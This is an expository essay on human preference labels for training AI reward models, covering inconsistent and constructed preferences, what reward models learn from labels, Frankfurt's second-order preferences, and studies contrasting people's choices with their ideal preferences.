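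The participant's choices imply that he prefers bet B to bet A, but his bids imply that he prefers A to 450 points and 450 points to B. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits all his answers. He knew the odds and the prizes, so false beliefs about the bets don't explain the cycle. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust it downward for the bet's other features, while a direct choice has no natural starting point. The student's bids fit this account. He named the prize itself for B, and for A he came down from 1,600 points but stopped well above the average result. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same reversals in Las Vegas, even with bets that lose money on average.

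Slovic concluded in *The construction of preference* (1995) that people form preferences when they need them, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have, and that different questions can produce different preferences. A developer who asks someone to choose between two options and another who asks the same person to price each option could therefore record opposite preferences. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers could not contradict themselves this way, because they picked an answer first and then priced its advantage. But the amounts they named may still depend on which number came to mind first.

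A constructed preference is still evidence about a person. The student's choices suggest that he likes to win, and his bids suggest that he likes large prizes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating it the same as a random click or a preference that changes with the wording of a request.

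### The same greeting at 10, 50 and 100

To look for unstable labels, Ghafouri and colleagues needed datasets in which the same person judged the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. The most widely used preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. The researchers found some in PRISM, which covers conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. PRISM's participants scored the models' answers from 1 to 100. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) contrasts this with Community Alignment, a dataset in which people only mark the best of four answers, so their ranking of the other three is unknown. The researchers also found repeats in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

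Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's own scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
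| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Neither overall rate measures only inconsistency. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt and answer. Most of the others paired one prompt with two differently worded answers, some of which may have deserved different scores. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. But the rate is still 54.0% when the prompts are allowed to be much less similar, so it probably reflects how widely people spread their scores more than how consistently they score the same thing.

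The most convincing cases are 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues read these and sorted them by the most plausible cause:

| Category | Pairs | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
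| Measurement artifact | 4 | The chatbot merely repeats the user's prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The chatbot agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The categories depend on the researchers' judgment. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such scores. The same reasoning would explain why all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. But the greeting's scores might instead reflect the replies shown beside it. PRISM's participants scored several answers to the same prompt, so a polite hello might get 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones. In that case, the person's preferences could be steady while the scores changed with the alternatives, as the choices of Sen's dinner guest did. All 44 pairs are inconsistent, so without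 the number of repeats that matched, nobody can work out how often people contradict themselves about identical text.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, which most of the 100 raters had scored. In four of the pairs, the prompts differ in ways that should affect the score. One prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online and its partner asks the same about teenagers, so a gap of 15 points may be reasonable. These four pairs produced about two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies.

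The remaining three pairs ask for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two requests within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in other technical language. In the four pairs that ought to differ, 7.9% of responses rated the apparently milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

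### Who counts as inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether unstable raters change which prompts are judged harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's scores. Most people's average ratios were below 1, so their scores generally varied less within a theme than in a random selection.

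The more consistent half of the raters, those with the lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In simulated five-rater panels, using only this half changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Using only the less consistent half also changed some verdicts, but fewer.

However, a high ratio does not show that a rater contradicts herself. Suppose a theme contains five requests, ranging from mild to extreme. One rater scores them all 90, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If their scores vary equally over the whole dataset, the second rater has a higher ratio and counts as less consistent, even if she is paying closer attention and would give the same scores tomorrow. The measure could therefore count people as more consistent because they condemn everything in a theme. That would help explain why the "consistent" raters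 are stricter, and why removing the others changes so many verdicts. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters for harm labels, but it is weak evidence that unstable preferences are the reason.

The findings are also about ratings, while most reward models learn from choices between answers. Someone who scores two answers at 80 and 60 on Monday and at 60 and 40 on Tuesday is inconsistent by the 15-point rule, but she would choose the same answer on both days. Choosing between two answers is often easier than placing one on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels improves a reward model, and they call this an open question.

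### Noise, averages and inattention

Developers can treat unstable labels as noise by using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each labeller's reliability. If somebody clicks at random, her estimated reliability falls towards zero and her labels stop affecting the scores. This works well for people who are unreliable on every topic. But in PluriHarms, inconsistency varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, and a rater's age, politics and other traits barely predicted it. The model would therefore need a reliability for each person on each topic, which takes many more labels per person to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues add that random clicks and context-dependent preferences need different remedies, because a developer can discard the clicks but may want to ask about the preferences more carefully.

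Averaging over many people also cancels out the effects of wording in some cases but not others, as two reworded pairs in PluriHarms show. In one, both versions are requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. The wording shifted the scores of 22% of raters by more than 30 points, but in both directions, so the averages were close, at 48.2 and 49.3. In the reactor pair, the wording shifted the scores of 24% of raters that far, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would only have measured that 15-point difference more precisely. The difference may not be an error, though, because one version describes raising reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms and the other describes maximising power output, which some raters may have read as less hostile.

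Inattention is a simpler explanation than missing or constructed preferences, but it probably doesn't account for all the large gaps between scores. A rater who drags a slider without reading could easily give "Hello" three different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, although someone can pass a check and stop reading later. The third reworded pair, about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, is better evidence against inattention. Only 5% of the raters gave its two versions scores more than 30 points apart. If carelessness alone explained the large gaps in the technical pairs, it should have produced about as many here. Raters probably found the bank questions easy and were less sure how to judge requests about reactors and software.

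### What labellers mean by "helpful"

A labeller can answer consistently and still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant. Suppose a user writes that her father has just been diagnosed with diabetes. One reply explains the disease, another comforts her, and a third lists what to do this week. Three labellers asked which reply is most helpful might each pick a different one, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third practical. If the developer repeats the question a month later, each labeller could give the same answer as before and so pass a test of consistency.

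Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. When this happens, the usual response to disagreement may be wrong. If the labellers want different things from a chatbot, the developer could personalise it. But they may all agree that a frightened person needs comfort first and disagree only about whether to call that "helpful", in which case a clearer question would be enough.

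A developer could investigate by asking the same labellers which reply is most informative, which is most comforting and which is most practical. If they agree on all three but still disagree about which is most "helpful", they must either understand the word differently or have different priorities. Interviews could help show which. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such interviews, along with statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups. They also advise developers to replace broad criteria with specific ones and examples. A reward model may combine labels from people with all three readings, in which case its score measures a mixture that none of them had in mind.

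### What the labels teach

Studies of preference datasets show that reward models learn a good deal from the labels. They would learn very little if most labels were non-attitudes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open-source reward model before and after training on Anthropic's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to mark the texts for 19 features and estimated how much each feature added to the score, with the others held constant. Before the training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The labels had evidently taught the model something that their designers wanted it to learn, and had made its scores depend less on style.

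The trained model still gave the rejected text the higher score in 26% of the pairs. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness did not favour either text, and Revel and colleagues, who read the texts themselves, also found them often hard to tell apart. A labeller forced to choose between such texts may well have no preference. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. Perhaps the reward model learned a general standard from the labels and applied it more consistently than the labellers had. But the two models may also share a bias, since both are language models trained on large amounts of text.

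Revel and colleagues chose their features in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the features emerge from the data. Their method represents the difference in meaning between two answers as a list of numbers, breaks it down into a few recurring features, and has a language model describe each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. They applied it to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

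| Dataset | Labellers reward | Labellers penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give a personal opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

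On average, the features accounted for 67% of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 explanations written by labellers in Community Alignment, 60.4% matched at least one feature that the method had found in the pair of answers being explained, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from those it hadn't found. Other methods give similar descriptions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses labels into a short list of written principles, which can reveal labellers' biases. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found that features for ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, are associated with human approval.

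Some preference datasets conflict. Anthropic's labellers wanted the model to deflect unethical requests, while visitors to Chatbot Arena voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reddit users preferred anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance, the reverse of what Community Alignment's labellers wanted. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Reddit data as 385,000 collective preferences between comments that people had written on 18 forums. These preferences come from forum readers reacting to other people, so we shouldn't expect them to match the judgments of paid workers comparing chatbots. A developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, may train a model on contradictory signals.

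These regularities show that labels are not mostly random clicks, but they don't show that the preferences existed beforehand. The choices of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were also predictable. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may have liked bold headings all along, or may like them only when skimming two long answers side by side.

The answers offered also limit what a label can record. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, so they differed more in substance. Even if someone has a firm view on sustainability, their choice can't show it when both answers treat sustainability the same way.

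Movva and colleagues have better evidence that individual labellers bring their own tastes. In Community Alignment, they used a few labels from each person to estimate how much that person cared about certain features, and this improved predictions of the same person's other picks. It would not have helped if people had no stable tastes. But a taste that lasts through a labelling session can still change by the next month, and only asking again would show whether it has. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

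## What are second-order preferences, and do they outrank first-order ones?

Someone can have a stable preference and wish she didn't. A labeller may choose the more flattering of two replies in every session and be annoyed with herself for liking flattery. Her preference for the flattering reply is first-order, because it is a preference for one thing over another. Her wish to care less about flattery is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which first-order preferences to have or act on.

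The standard examples are three drug addicts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). All three are physically addicted and take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates the craving and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. The willing addict is delighted with it. He would try to get it back if it faded (*Frankfurt's Theory*, teaching notes, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

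| Addict | Wants the drug? | Wants this desire to move him? | Takes the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Willing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanton | Yes | Has no view | Yes |

Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire be one's will. Someone can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so that he understands his patients better, and still make sure that he can never take any. Frankfurt thinks that free will consists in having the will one wants, and that nobody counts as a person without second-order volitions. He calls someone who lacks them a wanton. A wanton addict may be clever enough to plan how to get the drug, and may also want to give it up, but he has no preference about which of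 the two desires he acts on.

A log of when each man took the drug would look the same for all three. If a researcher offered them the drug or a glass of water, all three would pick the drug, so their preference labels would match too.

### A ranking of rankings

Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, gave the idea a notation in *Preference among Preferences*, the opening essay of The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. If X > Y means that a smoker prefers X to Y, her state of mind is

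smoking > abstaining

(abstaining > smoking) > (smoking > abstaining).

A smoker can consistently prefer smoking to abstaining and also wish she preferred abstaining, because the first preference compares a cigarette with no cigarette and the second compares two states of mind. In Jeffrey's decision theory, preferences rank propositions, and "she prefers abstaining" is a proposition, so both comparisons can go into one ordering.

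It is puzzling that a rational smoker would wish she preferred to abstain. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to her and abstaining 0, counting all the consequences, and she does whatever she prefers. Preferring to smoke then gets her 1 and preferring to abstain would get her 0, so by her own standards she already has the better preference.

One solution is that the two lines cover different stretches of time. If she is going to keep smoking anyway, skipping one cigarette does her lungs little good, but a lasting preference for abstaining would spare her all of them. In that case, her second-order preference is an ordinary preference about the next forty years. Another solution is that "smoking > abstaining" describes only her craving, not her judgment of what is best. Or she may mind the craving itself, because she hates depending on anything. She cares about the preference itself, apart from what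 it leads to, only in this last case.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained more broadly that economists gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to reflect her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual behaviour. The economist John Harsanyi had allowed two orderings, one for ethical preferences and one for subjective preferences. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that Sen objected to this because it gives a person no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. He proposed expressing moral judgments as rankings of whole preference rankings.

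Consider a student who uses a chatbot for her mathematics homework. It can give her a complete solution, a hint or no help. There are six ways to rank these options without ties, and her ranking of the rankings might begin like this:

| Place | Ranking of the options | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hint, no help, solution | What she would most like to prefer |
| 2 | Hint, solution, no help | An improvement that she thinks is within reach |
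| 3 | Solution, hint, no help | What she prefers now |

The remaining three rankings come lower. The table shows both her ideal and which changes short of it she would welcome. If she came to prefer hints to solutions, she would count that as progress, even if she still took the solution whenever there was no hint.

Her homework sessions would reveal very little of this. If she were offered every pair of options, she would pick the solution over the hint, the solution over nothing and the hint over nothing. These choices show how she currently ranks the three options, but not that she places this ranking third among the six possible ones. Those six rankings can themselves be ordered in 720 ways, and if she always acts on her current preferences, her choices are compatible with all 720.

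*Revealed Meta-Preferences*, a working paper by Silva-Leander, responds to Sen's critique by looking for other versions of the revealed preference axiom that apply to people who don't consistently maximise utility. One is an "axiom of revealed meta-preferences". Any such axiom has to assume something about how second-order preferences affect behaviour. That assumption therefore belongs with the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, and a record of choices can't supply it.

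In the 1989 essay *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis used second-order desires to define value. He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing he meant desiring to desire it, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* also notes. The unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't value it. Lewis's ideal conditions include imagining the thing as fully and vividly as possible, so a person's present second-order desires are only evidence of what is valuable. If the student has never imagined what it would be like to solve a hard problem alone, she may be wrong about which ranking belongs at the top.

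### Paying to remove an option

Observers can learn more by letting people choose which options they will face later. The student might switch off complete solutions on Sunday, knowing that she would ask for one on Monday night. Ulysses did the same when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a theory of such choices. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows that she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger out of reach. If people simply took the best thing on offer, nobody would pay for a shorter menu, because an extra dish could do no harm. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory it can:

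value of a menu = max(u + v) − max(v).

Here u is the value she gives a dish when it is the only one available, v is how tempting it is, and each maximum is taken over the dishes on the menu. She eats the dish with the highest u + v. If a more tempting dish is on the menu, resisting it lowers the menu's value to her by the difference in v between the two dishes.

Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate the formula with salad (u = 4, v = 0), fish (u = 2, v = 1) and a burger (u = 1, v = 4). The menus then work out as follows:

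| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 |
| Fish | Fish | 2 |
| Burger | Burger | 1 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Salad and burger | Burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |

When the menu has salad and a burger, she eats the burger, and a preference label would record only that. But she would give up as much as 3 beforehand to take the burger off the menu. When the menu has salad and fish, she eats the salad, as she would if the fish didn't tempt her. She would still give up 1 beforehand to take the fish off the menu.

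Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's choices between menus fit this formula if and only if they meet four conditions. Three are standard in economics, including completeness and transitivity. The new one is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two menus combined must be no better than A and no worse than B. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that real temptation may break this rule. Five desserts together might be harder to resist than the most tempting one alone, so two menus combined could be worse than either.

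The method fails with people who don't foresee temptation. Suppose the woman believes in the morning that the burger won't tempt her, so she takes its v to be 0. She then values the menu of salad and burger at 4, the same as salad alone, and pays nothing to shorten it. At noon she eats the burger. Someone who easily resists burgers would have chosen the same menu, so the choice of menu doesn't distinguish the two.

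It can also overlook people who foresee temptation but want to keep their options open. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends the theory to someone who expects temptation and is also unsure what will be best. Suppose there is an even chance that she will find the salad spoiled at lunchtime, which would lower its u from 4 to −4. Salad alone is then worth 0 on average, while salad and burger together are still worth 1, because she eats the burger either way. So she keeps the burger on the menu as insurance, though it tempts her as much as before.

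Even when someone does pay, the amount doesn't show how she copes with temptation. Suppose the salad alone is worth 4 to her, the fish alone 2, and a menu with both 3. These values fit a woman who always eats the salad, if the effort of resisting the fish lowers the menu's value by 1. They also fit a woman who makes no effort and eats the fish half the time, which gives an average of 3. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, found a general connection between these two kinds of model. An observer could tell the women apart by watching what they eat, so menu choices are most useful together with the ordinary choices that follow them.

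Inferring a second-order preference from any of this is a further step. The formula contains two rankings of lunches, but it doesn't rank those rankings. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care whether his appetite is the one he ought to have, could also book the vegetarian restaurant if he wanted to lose weight and expected to be hungry later. Paying to remove an option is good evidence that a person's desires conflict, and of which desire was stronger when they paid, but wanting to be a different sort of person is only one possible reason to do it.

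Gul and Pesendorfer say that the woman is unambiguously better off without the burger, because they judge her welfare by her morning ranking. This is sensible for most people and most lunches. But someone with an eating disorder might also pay to have only salad available, and her doctor would hope that she gave in to her hunger. People can also bind themselves in anger. A man may swear in front of all his friends never to speak to his brother again, so that he would lose face if he made peace after calming down. Being able to restrict your later choices doesn't make your earlier judgment better.

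### Why should the higher order win?

The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. Frankfurt holds that by forming this third desire, the addict identifies with the desire to abstain, and so can truthfully claim that the craving moves him against his will. Watson argues in his introduction to the anthology that higher-order desires are simply more desires, so the addict's third desire has no special authority over the other two unless he identifies with it in turn.

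In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters points out that calling a desire "higher" can mean that it is about another desire or that it has more authority, and that the second meaning doesn't follow from the first. Frankfurt admits in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

If the higher order did win automatically, there would be no reason to stop at the second. Teaching notes from Pomona College include questions about third-order and fourth-order volitions. Suppose a man wants an expensive watch, but thinks this is vain and wants to be rid of the desire. Later he decides that worrying about vanity is spoiling his life, and wants to be rid of the scruple. His third-order desire now supports his first-order one. If the highest order wins, he should buy the watch, unless he later forms a fourth-order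 desire to take his scruples more seriously.

Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, which settles the higher-order questions all at once. In 1987 he compared this to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once he is confident that further checks would give the same result. Frankfurt later described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's second-order desires, meaning that one has no wish to change them. This satisfaction is not another desire, so it needs no further endorsement.

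This is a good answer to the regress, but it doesn't show that a wholehearted person is right. Someone who checks a sum may make the same mistake each time. A wholehearted person may also have no wish to change because he is exhausted or has never met anyone who lives differently. Watson points to the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like the lives it assigns them. Their second-order volitions may well guide what they do. Watson concedes that indoctrination is a problem for his own theory too.

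People may also have conflicting second-order preferences. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person", which seems too strong, since many people want to be both more ambitious and more content, and they manage. But a developer who asked such a person what he would like to want could get different answers on different days.

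The important distinction in Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) is between desiring something and valuing it, which means thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing good in doing this, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who give up sex. One thinks sex has some value but a celibate life has more, so he regards abstaining as a loss worth bearing. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

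Watson distinguishes desires from values by their source. Hunger and anger arise regardless of what a person thinks is good, while her values come from her judgment of what is good. When she decides what to do, she usually asks which action is most worth doing, not which desire she wants to act on. If Watson is right, the unwilling addict wants to lose his craving because he has already judged that a life without the drug is better. His second-order preference gets its authority from that judgment, which a person could make without thinking about her desires at all.

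### Huckleberry Finn

Judgments can also be worse than the desires they oppose. Watson's second celibate believes the devil is behind his desires. He would lose nothing by abstaining if that were true, but it is probably false, and his judgment depends on it, much as the man who drank petrol relied on a mistaken belief about what was in his glass. A system that sided with his judgment would help him fight harmless desires.

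In the best-known case, from Mark Twain, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery on a raft. Huck grew up among slaveholders and believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, he can't go through with it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong, and blames his upbringing for making him too weak to do right. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in 1974 that Huck's sympathy was a better guide than his principles, and almost every modern reader would agree.

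A defender of reflection could fairly answer that Huck hasn't reflected enough. If he knew more and fully imagined Jim's life, he would want to want to help Jim, so Lewis's definition gives the right result. But this defence relies on better knowledge and imagination, which would improve Huck's first-order desires just as much. It also offers little help to an observer who can't put Huck in ideal conditions. If she asked him on the raft what he would like to want, he might well say he would like to be the kind of boy who turns Jim in. His behaviour when the men question him is better evidence of what he would value if he understood more.

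The example doesn't support always siding with sympathy, either. A nurse may find it unbearable to hurt a crying child and give the injection anyway because she knows it prevents disease. In both cases, the better motive is the one that responds to what matters in the situation. Huck sympathizes with Jim after coming to know him over weeks on the river, but he took his principle from a town he has never thought to question. The nurse feels sympathy only because the child is crying, while her principle is based on preventing the disease.

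Second-order preferences therefore don't outrank first-order ones in general. They matter most for choices that would change or preserve a desire, such as whether the addict should enter a clinic or the student should switch off complete solutions. The addict's dislike of his craving is a reason to offer him treatment, even if the craving is stronger. For an ordinary choice, such as what to have for lunch, a second-order preference is a sign that the person sees some objection to what she is about to pick, though whether it is a good objection depends on her reasons.

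### Wanting to want, and thinking that one should

People usually learn of each other's second-order preferences by asking, and the answers are hard to interpret. Suppose a woman says she wishes she didn't want to watch short videos every evening. She may want to lose the desire, or she may only believe that a serious person would want to lose it, or think this is the respectable thing to tell an interviewer. In Sen's terms, she may be reporting how her parents or colleagues would rank the rankings. Huck's case is ambiguous in the same way. He believes he ought to want to turn Jim in, but he soon gives up trying to become a boy who wants to.

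She may also object only to the consequences of the desire. One test is to ask an addict whether he would still want to be free of his craving if the drug were cheap, legal and harmless. If he wouldn't, he objects to losing his health and money, not to the craving. The woman might likewise mind the videos only because they keep her up until two in the morning. If so, an app that stopped at eleven would give her everything she wants.

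Another test is to offer her an easy way to lose the desire. If she refused to press a button that would permanently stop her caring about the videos, that would cast some doubt on her wish. Weakness of will, which Mill called infirmity of character, could explain why she fails to give up the videos over several months, but it doesn't explain well why she would refuse to press a button once. Her refusal wouldn't settle the matter, though, since she might distrust the button.

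Even sincere second-order preferences may be adaptations to bad circumstances. In Aesop's fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People can adapt both their first-order and second-order preferences in this way. A girl whose village keeps girls out of school may stop wanting to study, and then be glad that she stopped, because the wish only made her unhappy. Her first-order and second-order preferences now agree and she has no wish to change either, so she is wholehearted by Frankfurt's later standard.

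Some adaptation is healthy. A runner who loses a leg may come to care about music instead, and it would be insulting to treat his love of music as a symptom of his injury. The difference between him and the girl probably lies in the reasons each could give. He can explain what he hears in a string quartet without mentioning his leg, while she may have little to say against studying except that she was never going to be allowed to do it. Even this is uncertain, because people are good at finding reasons for what they have had to accept.

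Products can change people in the same way. Suppose the users of a video app are mostly unwilling addicts, who watch for hours and wish they didn't. The company could make the app easier to put down. Or it could congratulate users on their viewing streaks and introduce them to other enthusiasts until they were proud of how much they watched. Either policy would bring users' desires into line with what they want to desire, so a survey afterward would find little conflict between the two. To tell which of the two had changed, the company would need to know what users thought of their viewing before the policy began.

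## How often do choices and considered judgments come apart?

A researcher can look for a gap between choices and judgments by recording what people choose and then asking what they think of the choice. Suppose a woman watches a video about a celebrity's divorce and says afterwards that she would rather have seen something else. Her click and her answer don't show which of several explanations is right. She may wish she weren't drawn to gossip, which is a second-order preference. She may have changed her mind since she clicked. She may have learned that the video was duller than its title promised. Or she may be saying what she thinks a sensible adult would say.

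How often people's choices differ from their considered judgments depends on what they are choosing. Few people who buy a bag of rice would, on reflection, prefer a different one. The studies below cover news, social media and chatbot advice, where researchers expected to find a difference, so their figures don't give a rate for choices in general.

### Articles people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built two versions of a news recommender. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's actual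 and ideal ratings of ten of the articles from how likely that person said they were to read or save the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the reading and saving questions about the 42 articles, and the system recommended one of the other ten. Some people got the article that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. The system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips when it used ideal preferences, and a paternity scandal when it used actual ones. People could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whichever they chose, so the later ratings don't come only from people who accepted it.

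These are the results for the 2,504 people whose two recommendations would have differed, with ratings on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Based on actual preferences | Based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Thought beforehand that the recommendation would make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
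| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the last two are small. New information doesn't explain them well. The articles based on ideals scored 0.69 points higher on making people better off before anyone had read them and 0.71 points higher afterwards, so reading them hardly affected the comparison. Some people may have changed their minds, though. Among those who turned down their recommended article but had to read it anyway, people given one based on ideals said they were 0.27 points more likely to read similar articles in future. Khambatta and colleagues had not predicted this, so it needs confirming.

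That leaves second-order preferences and answers given to look good. The researchers define an ideal preference as one that a person wants to have, which makes it second-order. But they asked how much people would "IDEALLY" want to read an article, and some may have taken this to mean "if I had more time". Someone who would like to read about pensions when he has more time may still be happy with his taste for gossip. Others may have said that finance tips left them better off because finance tips are supposed to do that. The higher price is some evidence that people meant what they said, but it was only 35 cents higher and nobody had to pay it.

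People's actual and ideal preferences also agreed more often than these results suggest. For 450 of the 898 people in the first study, the models would have recommended the same article whether they used actual or ideal preferences, even though the researchers had chosen the ten articles because their actual and ideal ratings differed widely. For the other 448, the article based on ideal preferences scored 15 points higher on ideal preference than the one based on actual preferences, but only 4 points lower on actual preference. Most of these people could probably have been given an article closer to their ideals that they wanted almost as much. The count of 450 is approximate because the models' predictions were often wrong. The article they ranked first was among a person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess.

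### Tweets that hold attention

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied a feed that people were already using. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

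Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random political tweet from the recent set would be rated higher than a random one from the algorithm's set about 55% of the time. The authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the algorithm's political tweets than in the recent ones, so the algorithm changed the tone of political tweets much more than it changed how much people wanted to see them.

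Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed than with a chronological one. This agrees with what people said they wanted from tweets in general, but conflicts with what they said about political tweets. However, Milli and colleagues compared people's answers with the tweets an algorithm selected, not with what people clicked on. The algorithm may have wrongly predicted that people would engage with some of the unwanted political tweets, and in those cases what people did matches what they said.

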